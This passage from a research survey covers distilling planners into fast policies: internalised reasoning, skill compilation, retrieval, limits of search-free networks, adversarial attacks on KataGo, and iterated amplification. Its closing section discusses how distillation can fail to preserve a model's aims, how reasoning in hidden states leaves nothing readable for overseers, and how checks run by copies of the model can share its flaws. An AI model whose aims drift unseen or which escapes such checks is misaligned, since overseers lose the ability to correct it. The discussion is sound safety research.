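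The steps vary more between word problems, which may explain the difference. A developer can also stop partway through removing the steps. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do 11-digit multiplication entirely without written steps, but a partly trained version was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out every step.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the method some theoretical support in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. They studied parity, where each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of $k$ of them, in positions the model has to discover. Standard gradient-based training can't feasibly learn this from answers alone when the lists are long. With $k = 8$, the written steps are four products of pairs, then two products of those, then the answer. Deleting one value at a time takes seven stages, but Huang and colleagues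 delete a whole level at a time, which takes $\log_2 8 = 3$. They proved that a transformer with one layer per level then learns the task from a manageable number of examples, with each layer computing one level of products. However, their simplified network has multiplication built in and a fixed pattern of which levels can take input from which, so it only has to learn which values to pair.

### Rewarding short correct answers

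Reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning without anyone choosing which steps to delete. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and the mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same problem. Suppose these average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A correct answer of 800 tokens earns 0.95 and one of 1,200 tokens earns 0.85. Any correct answer still beats a wrong one, and a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens carries no extra penalty for being hard.

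Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 100 steps. On MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, $\alpha = 0.1$ cut the average answer from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, $\alpha = 0.2$ cut the average from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Answers also got shorter when $\alpha$ was 0, so the penalty explains only part of these reductions. Compared with that run, $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME, so the penalty shortened answers more on easier problems. At $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy fell further.

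GRPO often divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can stop $\alpha$ from controlling the strength of the length penalty. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and their spread is proportional to $\alpha$. The division then cancels $\alpha$, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. When Arora and Zanette used this rescaling, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

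### Reasoning in hidden states

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. To reason in writing, the model must turn the final hidden state into a word at every step and then read the word back. Some methods train the model to reason without writing words, which leaves no readable reasoning to check.

*DART* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places 20 identical blank tokens after the question, which the model processes in a single pass before answering. During training, the same model also solves the problem with written steps, and an extra loss penalises differences between the two versions' hidden states just before the answer. This loss accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42.6% to 33.7%.

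The table compares methods on GSM8K, all with Llama-3.2-1B. CODI also reasons in hidden states, but generates them one after another.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 32.5% | 36 ms |
| Stepwise internalisation | 19.0% | 36 ms |
| DART | 42.6% | 37 ms |
| CODI | 55.6% | 143 ms |
| Written steps | 58.8% | 425 ms |

DART kept 38% of the gain from written reasoning steps and added almost no delay. CODI kept 88% but took about four times as long as DART, which suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from doing steps in sequence. Stepwise internalisation did worse than training on answers alone, but that result comes from the CODI paper, which proposes a competing method.

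*System-1.5 Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sequence of hidden states but uses less computation on some of them. The first stage of distillation trains a student to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes its steps. The second adds a small switch to each layer that can end a step's processing early and pass its hidden state directly to the next step. To train the switches, Wang and colleagues break each written solution into sub-questions. The loss encourages early exits for sub-questions that stand alone and full processing for those that combine earlier results. They report accuracy comparable to written reasoning on GSM8K, at more than 20 times the speed and with over 90% fewer tokens. However, whether a sub-question depends on earlier results is only a rough guide to its difficulty. When 12 × 34 is split into two multiplications and an addition, the multiplications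 stand alone but are harder than the addition that combines them.

### Mixing full and answer-only examples

Developers who don't want to give up written reasoning altogether can train one model to answer with or without it. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Some training examples pair an instruction to think carefully with the teacher's full reasoning, and others pair an instruction to answer directly with only its final response. Li and colleagues chose which examples kept the reasoning either at random or by difficulty. When choosing by difficulty, they kept it if DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning had given different answers.

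The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average token count in brackets. In the middle mode, the model is prompted to think carefully, but the software does not force it to open a reasoning block.

| Training examples | Told to answer directly | Free to choose | Made to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 34.0% (321) | 32.4% (541) | – |
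| Full reasoning only | 36.3% (5,134) | 37.3% (7,817) | 37.6% (8,741) |
| Random mix, 60% full | 34.1% (730) | 35.3% (1,683) | 37.5% (7,140) |
| Mix by difficulty | 34.5% (799) | 35.1% (2,033) | 38.9% (7,562) |

The untrained model scored 29.0%, so training on answers alone kept 58% of the gain from full reasoning while using about 1/27 as many tokens. These answers still contain short reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1's final responses usually summarise the solution.

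The main benefit of mixing is control over response length. When told to answer directly, a student trained only on full reasoning still wrote over 5,000 tokens, while students trained on a mix wrote fewer than 900. Mixing by difficulty also gave the highest accuracy, but its lead of 1.3 points over full reasoning is within the margin of error.

### Replacing model calls with code

For a sufficiently regular task, the fast policy can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model writes a program that plays a game or controls a simulated robot without any further model calls. The model starts from a simple working program, proposes a change and receives the new version's score. The software keeps a change only if the score improves, and tests the final program on fresh random seeds.

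On 27 standard control tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the initial programs averaged 0.204 and the best set of distilled programs, written by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728. Neural networks trained with PPO averaged 0.656. Building the programs took 23 hours, compared with 5.1 for PPO, but they run on an ordinary processor. Most of the programs' lead over PPO came from tasks with a short list of possible actions. PPO was trained only once per task, for at most a million steps, so longer training might narrow the gap. Zheng and colleagues don't report a score for the language model controlling these tasks directly, so we don't know how much of its gain the programs retain.

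The model's knowledge seems to matter, in addition to trial and error. Zheng and colleagues kept the model that ran the experiments fixed and changed only the model that proposed programs. Scores were 0.718 and 0.705 with two strong proposers, and 0.642 and 0.646 with two weaker ones.

Like the small networks in SCOUT, such programs cannot read ordinary text. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillCache, a system that keeps the model for the parts that need it. SkillCache works with agent skills, which are written procedures and scripts for recurring jobs. It records one completed run, then a language model turns the mechanical steps into programs and leaves the judgements as written instructions. With duplicate orders, for example, a program could fetch the order history and find matching items, and the model could decide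 which order to cancel. SkillCache replays the programs before storing them. On later requests, it runs them in sequence and calls the model only for a judgement, a missing input or a failed step.

On 87 tasks, repeating an identical request this way used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, and average scores barely changed. The savings were about as large when Ni and colleagues changed the input data, file names or wording, but three of the stored procedures gave wrong answers on new data because they contained values from the original request. Procedures compiled from Opus's runs also raised the scores of three open-weight models by 16 to 25 percentage points, so they can transfer skill between models without training.

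The model needed to watch a real run to compile a skill efficiently. On 58 of 84 tasks, compiling a skill from its instructions alone and running it once used more tokens than following the skill directly, often because the program relied on wrong guesses about the environment.

### Looking up examples instead of training

A developer can also show the student relevant examples while it works, without changing its weights. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, stored a few hundred runs by the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each step, their software finds the most similar moments in those runs and adds short excerpts, including the teacher's reasoning, to the prompt of the student, the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini.

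On ALFWorld's household tasks, this raised the student's score from 18% to 87%, compared with the teacher's 89%, at 43% of the teacher's cost. On AppWorld's phone errands, the student's score rose from 28% to 55%, compared with the teacher's 83%, at 15% of the cost. The student closed 97% of the gap with the teacher on ALFWorld and 49% on AppWorld. Many of the remaining AppWorld failures seem to come from missing examples. In one, the student had to delete songs from a queue, and none of the excerpts showed how.

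Retrieval saves money only because the student costs less per token than the teacher. On ALFWorld, the student read about 62,000 tokens per task, while the teacher read about 16,000. Fine-tuning stores the lessons in the weights, so the student doesn't have to reread them for each task. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini scored 94% on ALFWorld, but Sarukkai and colleagues could not get fine-tuning to work on AppWorld, where their trained Llama model solved no tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues later trained smaller models on AppWorld successfully, so the obstacle was probably the training recipe. Retrieval is still easier to set up and update, because a developer can add new examples without retraining the model.

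### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose that collecting data and training the student cost $D$, and that each task costs $p$ with the planner and $s$ with the student. After $N$ tasks, the planner has cost $Np$ and the student $D + Ns$. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{D}{p - s}$$

If $D$ is 12,000, $p$ is 10 and $s$ is 2.5, the student saves 7.5 per task, so distillation breaks even after 1,600 tasks.

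Methods that train no model can break even much sooner. Sarukkai and colleagues spent $29.50 on example runs for ALFWorld and saved 3.5 cents per task with their full system, which also consults the teacher on some steps, so it breaks even after 843 tasks. On AppWorld, where each task costs more, it breaks even after 207. Compiling all 87 of Ni and colleagues' skills with Sonnet cost $67, and reusing each skill once saved $64 in total, so recovering the cost took an average of 1.1 reuses per skill. With Opus, it took 1.5.

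The rule assumes that the student performs as well as the planner. The AppWorld system solved 66% of tasks, compared with 83% for its teacher, and the figure of 207 does not account for the extra failures.

The calculation also assumes that the environment stays the same. If a website changes and the student needs retraining, the calculation starts again. A retraining that costs 6,000 breaks even only if the new student handles at least 800 tasks (6,000 / 7.5) before the next change. A planner that works from the current page may not need an update. None of these studies measured how often a student would need retraining, and Ni and colleagues leave open how to tell when a stored procedure is out of date. Dualformer's failure on sparse mazes suggests that even a change that looks harmless can make retraining necessary.

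### Handing hard cases to the planner

The fast policy can pass some tasks to the planner. If it tries every task first and passes on a fraction $h$, the average cost per task is $s + hp$. In the example above, passing on 20% of tasks raises the average cost from 2.5 to 4.5 and the break-even point from 1,600 tasks to about 2,180. This can be worthwhile if the system passes on the tasks that need the planner.

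In Sarukkai and colleagues' method, the student proposes three actions at each step, and the teacher acts instead if they differ. On AppWorld, where different code can do the same thing, a model judges whether the proposals are equivalent. When the student also received retrieved examples, the teacher took over on 4% of ALFWorld steps, and success rose from 87% to 96%. The teacher alone scored 89% without the examples and 94% with them. On AppWorld, the teacher took over on 22% of steps, and success rose from 55% to 66% while the cost nearly doubled.

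Disagreement is not always a good guide to difficulty. Without retrieved examples, using it to choose which steps to hand to the teacher worked well on ALFWorld, giving 63% success at 42% of the teacher's cost, while random handovers gave 64% at 56%. On AppWorld it gave 41% success at 30% of the cost. Random handovers gave 33% at 22% and 47% at 39%, so they would have done about as well at the same cost. A student can also make the same mistake three times, in which case its answers agree and the step is not handed to the teacher.

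Where people have rated tasks by difficulty, those ratings can also be used to choose which tasks go to the teacher. AppWorld's developers sorted its tasks into three difficulty levels. Sarukkai and colleagues' system trailed the teacher by 5 percentage points on the easiest level and 28 on the hardest. Sending all of the hardest tasks to the teacher raised overall success to 78%, at 71% of the teacher's cost.

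A model trained both with and without reasoning traces can choose whether to produce one. Dualformer's successful routes more often came with a trace when mazes were larger or had more walls. The model may have chosen to search more on harder mazes, or its answers without a trace may simply have failed more often there and so been excluded from the count.

An error message from a compiled program is a clear signal to call the model. SkillCache handed back a failed program in only 11 of 481 runs. But a program can also finish normally with the wrong result. When Ni and colleagues compiled skills without watching a run, the programs failed visibly on 32 tasks, and the model could step in. On another 10 tasks, a program returned a wrong answer with no error, and nine of those scored zero.

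## What a policy without search cannot do

Suppose a game offers 30 legal moves at every turn. Looking four turns ahead then means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. A planner can evaluate the position at the end of each one. A policy that writes no reasoning runs its network once to choose a move. The computation in that pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, but not on how hard the position is.

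These numbers overstate the planner's advantage, since good planners skip most of the tree. In a two-player game, alpha-beta pruning, a standard method that drops branches which can't affect the choice, can examine as few as 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions. A trained network can also recognise many good moves without looking ahead. The network is more firmly limited on long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, because a single pass through it uses a fixed number of layers.

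A model can get around this limit by writing, because each written token gives it another pass and can store an intermediate result for later passes. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can carry information across resets only by reading a whiteboard and adding one word to it each time.

### How much written steps add

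In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it writes before answering grows with the input length $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but not directed graph connectivity |
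| About n | Any task that a finite-state machine can do |
| About n² | Directed graph connectivity |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Directed graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another along one-way links, which is a basic form of search.

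The limits assume that the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to store a position in the text. They also assume widely held conjectures in complexity theory, such as that fixed-depth circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine. The positive results idealise the transformer further by assuming that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and that normalisation is slightly more flexible than usual. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

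The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs up to a certain size, which grows quickly as layers are added. In its construction, 32 layers are enough to determine connectivity in graphs with about a hundred points, and 80 layers are enough for a billion or more. An ordinary large model could therefore have enough layers for any graph that fits in its prompt. But a chess position doesn't come with a list of its 810,000 futures, so the network would have to generate them as well as search them.

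Some planning problems are too hard for a policy even when it writes out intermediate steps. Generalized Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If none exists, no transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve every level, and no planner can do so in polynomial time either.

### Solving every case and solving most of them

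A policy may fail on some inputs and still do well on the ones it usually receives. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach on the task's usual inputs. If failures are rare, the ceiling can be close to 100% even when no such circuit is perfect. At the other extreme, the ceiling is no better than guessing.

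Their example of this extreme amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of random rotations. A random guess at the final orientation is right 1.7% of the time, and for long lists no fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better (again assuming that such circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine). Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to answer without writing these steps could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

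A student distilled from a planner to answer in one pass is still a fixed-depth circuit, so it has the same limit on sequential computation as any other one-pass model. If the planner's advantage on a task comes from long chains of dependent steps, a student that writes no intermediate steps can't keep all of that advantage on long inputs.

For most practical tasks, nobody knows how well a policy can do without search. He and colleagues erased the reasoning of four open models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. He and colleagues treat this as the share that needs no serial computation. The true share may be higher, because these models had learned to answer after reasoning, and training them to answer directly might raise their scores. One such training method, stepwise internalisation,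 raised accuracy on multiplication.

Low accuracy can also come from training rather than from a limit on what the network can compute. On one of the other tracking tasks, models without written steps could in principle reach 100% accuracy, but they reached only 25% on long inputs because training did not find suitable weights.

### Learning to search a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether training produces such weights for search. Each input gives a graph's one-way links, a start point and a goal, and the model must name the next point on a route to the goal. Simple proofs have the same form. Suppose the task is to prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. The rules might lead from "mammal" to "has fur" and then to "sheds", a dead end, or from "mammal" to "warm-blooded" and then to "can shiver". The right first step is "warm-blooded",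 and finding it requires looking at least two steps ahead.

In ordinary random graphs, one or two steps of look-ahead are usually enough to find the goal, and a transformer trained on such graphs did badly when the goal was further away. Saparov and colleagues therefore built training graphs in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. With 883 million of these examples, a six-layer transformer became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

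They then traced how this network found its answers. It worked on every point in the graph at once, rather than following one branch at a time as a depth-first search does. It stored the set of points reachable from each point, and each layer merged overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer. However, a model trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, so it had not learned a fully general procedure.

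Saparov and colleagues trained 14 models for each graph size, each from different random starting weights, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger models didn't learn it more reliably. Letting the model write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed to three, but larger graphs still made training harder.

The networks in these experiments were tiny, and much larger ones might behave differently. The training examples also affect what a network learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a random graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains, because they had learned the shortcut of calling two points connected if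 both have many links.

Ye and colleagues explain the failure using a simplified transformer. They prove that with $L$ layers it can handle distances up to $3^L$. Two layers reach a distance of 9, so the model could have solved the two chains. But many of its training graphs contained longer distances that it could not solve properly, and training on them reinforced the shortcut. When the training set contained only graphs within the model's reach, both simplified and standard transformers learned the real algorithm.

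If this result extends to distillation, a planner's decisions on problems beyond the student's depth could teach the student shortcuts that also worsen its answers on easier problems. Leaving out the harder problems might then help, although they are also where the planner adds most. None of these studies tested this on a planner's decisions.

Learning to search is easier when the environment reveals the tree gradually. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that discovers a hidden tree through its own actions. Such an agent gets a new forward pass after every observation, but it has to take real actions to search.

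### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Some networks learn to look ahead within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy network from Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, so it is a distilled policy.

The study uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In its running example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. A network could choose the sacrifice because the move resembles successful sacrifices, or because the network has represented the checkmate that follows.

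Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to tell these apart. Leela keeps a separate hidden state for each square of the board. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied one square's hidden state from the altered run into the original run. If this made Leela give the right move a much lower probability, the hidden state it replaced held information Leela needed.

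The network only has to choose the first move, but the square where the *third* move would land was unusually important. Patching that square in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the ordinary squares lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

A second intervention blocked the flow of information between squares. One part of layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting this connection to zero had a larger effect than removing all 4,095 other connections in the same part. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, it lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could also predict the third move from the network's hidden states with 92% accuracy, compared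 with 15% for a network with random weights.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the classifier, because a network can contain information that it never uses. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, and the interventions had weaker effects when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. They also studied only one line of play, whereas a search compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found signs that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior depends heavily on the position.

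A policy's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles where the policy doesn't choose the right move, and attributes the failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead. A planner can partly correct this, because further trials can show that a natural-looking move loses.

### Plans in Sokoban and patterns in tic-tac-toe

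In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a planner as a teacher. The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly, here three times per action, and carries its hidden state forward.

Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's internal state where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

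Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans in levels they built with a short route and a long one. They altered the hidden state to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved 90% to 99% of levels by the long route when they redirected its own path, and 56% to 81% when they redirected a box. Comparable changes based on random classifiers worked in about 28% to 34% of levels for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box. The hidden plan therefore influences what the agent does over many steps.

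In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about language models. They used reinforcement learning to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, with rewards based on a complete search of the game. With the same output format, the models found the best move 0.4% to 8% of the time before training and 27% to 76% after.

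The models' internal representations changed much less than their play. In a middle layer of the best model, a standard measure of separation between boards at different stages of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 with training. For strategic situations, such as having to block a winning line, the measure rose only from 82 to 194. Classifiers could identify these situations from the representations no better after training than before. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time, which suggests they responded more to the description of the board than to its structure.

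Nagar and Tan read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed any comparison of moves in the written text. To test whether the hidden states caused the model's answer, they copied them between pairs of boards with different best moves. Copying at the answer position in a late layer switched the model's answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. This shows where the choice is stored, but not how the model made it.

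The three studies are compatible. Leela and the Sokoban agent trained extensively on games in which players do badly if they don't look ahead, while much of tic-tac-toe is recognising lines that are nearly complete. Together, the studies show that training can put look-ahead into a network's weights, but that better play doesn't prove that it has.

### Spending more on a hard decision

A planner can run 10 trials on an easy decision and 410 on a hard one. If one decision in ten is hard, it averages 50 trials per decision. A policy that writes no reasoning before acting uses one pass for every decision, easy or hard. It can hand a hard case to a planner, as some systems in the previous section do, but it can't work on the case for longer itself.

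A policy that writes out its reasoning keeps some of search's ability to improve an answer with more computation. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 competition problems and made it answer immediately. It scored 13% with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The extra tokens have to record intermediate results. Filler tokens let the network do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so they can't raise accuracy on a task above the limit set by the number of sequential steps.

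The Sokoban agent shows that a network can also vary how much it computes without writing out steps. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its network ran 15 more times. The plans in its hidden state became more accurate, and it solved more levels. A transformer can do something similar if it repeats a block of layers more often for longer inputs. For graph connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the number of repetitions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, while the number of written steps must grow faster.

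Both cases depend on an architecture designed to repeat its layers. An ordinary transformer that is trained to imitate a planner and does not write out its reasoning cannot vary how much computation it spends on a decision.

### Beating KataGo with and without search

A program that can search longer can still make mistakes. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learns by expert iteration, as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to find positions that KataGo handles badly. The attackers, which lose to amateurs, could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

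A game of Go ends when both players pass, and one attack leads KataGo's network to pass while the network is behind on points. Another, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. The first five rows of the table come from the original study and the last four from the later one.

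| Attack | KataGo version | Search trials per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 2022 | None | 99.9% |
| Passing | 2022 | 8 | 15% |
| Cyclic | 2022, with a fix for passing | None | 100% |
| Cyclic | 2022, with a fix for passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Gift of two stones | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic, retrained | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
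| Cyclic, retrained | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Cyclic, retrained | After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

Eight trials per move were enough to stop most of the passing attacks, because the loss comes immediately after the mistake. However, an attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of the time. Search helped much less against the cyclic attack. With 4,096 trials per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but still lost nearly every game.

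A likely reason is that the planner relies on the network it is meant to correct. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, most branches look safe until the search reaches the capture.

The defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat the previous attacker if it ran at least 16 trials per move, but it remained vulnerable with very little search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, then won 81% of games against the defended program when it ran 512 trials per move. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which lost to cyclic attacks as well.

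The win rates in the table come from several networks and attackers, so they don't form a single curve. They also come from games against opponents that were built to find weaknesses and are rare in normal play. But a student that copies a planner with such a weakness will probably inherit it, without the partial protection that search provides.

### When the rules or tools change

The gift attack shows how a learned habit can conflict with a rule. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could immediately recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position makes the recapture illegal. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Additional search weakens this attack more than it weakens the cyclic attacks, probably because the search applies the rule exactly and reaches the illegal recapture within a few moves.

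The same reasoning applies to an agent whose tools change. Suppose the shop in the duplicate-order example moves the cancellation link from its help pages to the order history. A planner that tries out actions on the new site finds that the help pages no longer lead to a cancellation, and its trials shift to the order history. A student that cloned the old decisions still gives the help pages the highest probability until it is retrained. It may recover if it writes reasoning or reads the page carefully, but its training does not particularly encourage this.

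The planner's advantage depends on a correct model of the new site. If it used a simulator of the old site, it would also choose the help pages, but with far more computation. Its value estimates may also be wrong for pages it has never seen.

A fast policy that has learned to plan internally may adapt as well. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a Sokoban level and the routes in the agent's hidden state change to match. They chose these examples as illustrations and do not report a success rate. By contrast, the connectivity models that had learned a shortcut failed when the graphs changed shape. The best tic-tac-toe model's score fell from 73% to 44% when Nagar and Tan drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words, although the rules were the same.

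Language agents can carry habits into environments where those habits do harm. The clearest case so far is Kong and colleagues' student, which was trained on household tasks. On customer-service tasks, it often made tool calls before the customer had supplied the information the calls required. Some stored procedures in SkillCache also reused values from an old request on new data, and EXACT's action-cloned web agent did far worse on unseen tasks than on its training tasks.

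These results mix several kinds of change, and none compares the student with a planner that has a correct model of the changed environment. A cleaner test would train a student to imitate a planner on one version of a website, change a single rule, and then run the student, the base model it was trained from and the planner on the new version. Including the base model would show whether the student had learned habits that made it perform worse than it would have without that training.

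## Consequences for human oversight

Expert iteration needs an outside measure of success, such as the rules that decide who has won a game of Go. Many tasks lack one. A city may need ten years to find out whether a new transit system works, and one person may be unable to judge the plans in advance. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a loop for such tasks in which a person's judgement replaces the rules. They hoped it would also make powerful AI systems safer. That depends largely on what a model keeps when it learns to imitate a slower system that people can supervise.

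### Iterated amplification

Their method, iterated amplification, alternates two steps. In amplification, a person $H$ works on a hard question with several copies of the current model $X$. The person splits the question into easier ones, gets answers to those from the copies, and combines them. In distillation, the model trains to give the combined answer directly. The person then works with the improved model:

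$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\left(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\right)$$

The team, a person working with copies of the model, plays the planner's role in expert iteration, and the model is the apprentice. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask the copies to estimate costs and look for risks, and would then decide how much those risks matter. That decision is a value judgement, and nothing outside the team defines the right answer, so the model has to learn the person's goal from the same examples that teach it the skill. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part and helps generate the training data.

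Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after, say, 32 shuffles. The program queries one copy of the model for the item's position after 16 shuffles, then queries another for where an item starting there ends up after 16 more. Once the model can handle 16 shuffles, the program and the copies together can handle 32, and the model then learns to answer for 32 directly.

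On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can work without an outside reward, at least on tasks like these. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the experiments don't show that people can split up real problems this way.

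### The safety argument

The argument for safety works like a proof by induction. A system's aims, or intentions, are here whatever its choices tend to bring about, including in situations that its training never covered. The argument needs four premises:

1. The person's aims are acceptable, and the first model is too weak to do harm.
2. If the model's aims are acceptable, so are those of a team made up of the person and several copies of it.
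3. The team performs better than one copy of the model.
4. The distilled model keeps enough of the team's skill to be useful, and it also keeps the team's aims.

If all of this holds in every round, the model becomes more capable while its aims stay acceptable. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that the team outperforms a single copy. They defend it by pointing to human organisations, which often do better than individuals. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

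A team of acceptable members may not itself be acceptable. The method can handle documents too long for the person to read because the person looks only at small parts and leaves the rest to the copies. Everyone could then miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares distant parts, even if each member did its own job well.

### Whether aims survive distillation

The claim that distillation preserves aims is the hardest to defend. Training rewards the model for matching the team's answers on the training questions, and two models can give the same answers there for different reasons. If a planner avoids messaging the seller about a duplicate order because a message can't be undone, its student might learn to avoid irreversible actions, or only to avoid the message button on that shop's pages. An overseer who watches the student only in that shop can't tell which it learned.

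Iterated amplification makes this harder to check because it discards the steps that the person took part in. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also means the person has supervised a procedure that the final model doesn't use.

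One reply, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is to have the amplified team also oversee the model whenever training changes it. This could catch a model whose aims have drifted, provided the team can recognise the drift. But the team consists largely of copies of that model, so a flaw they all share could weaken the check as well.

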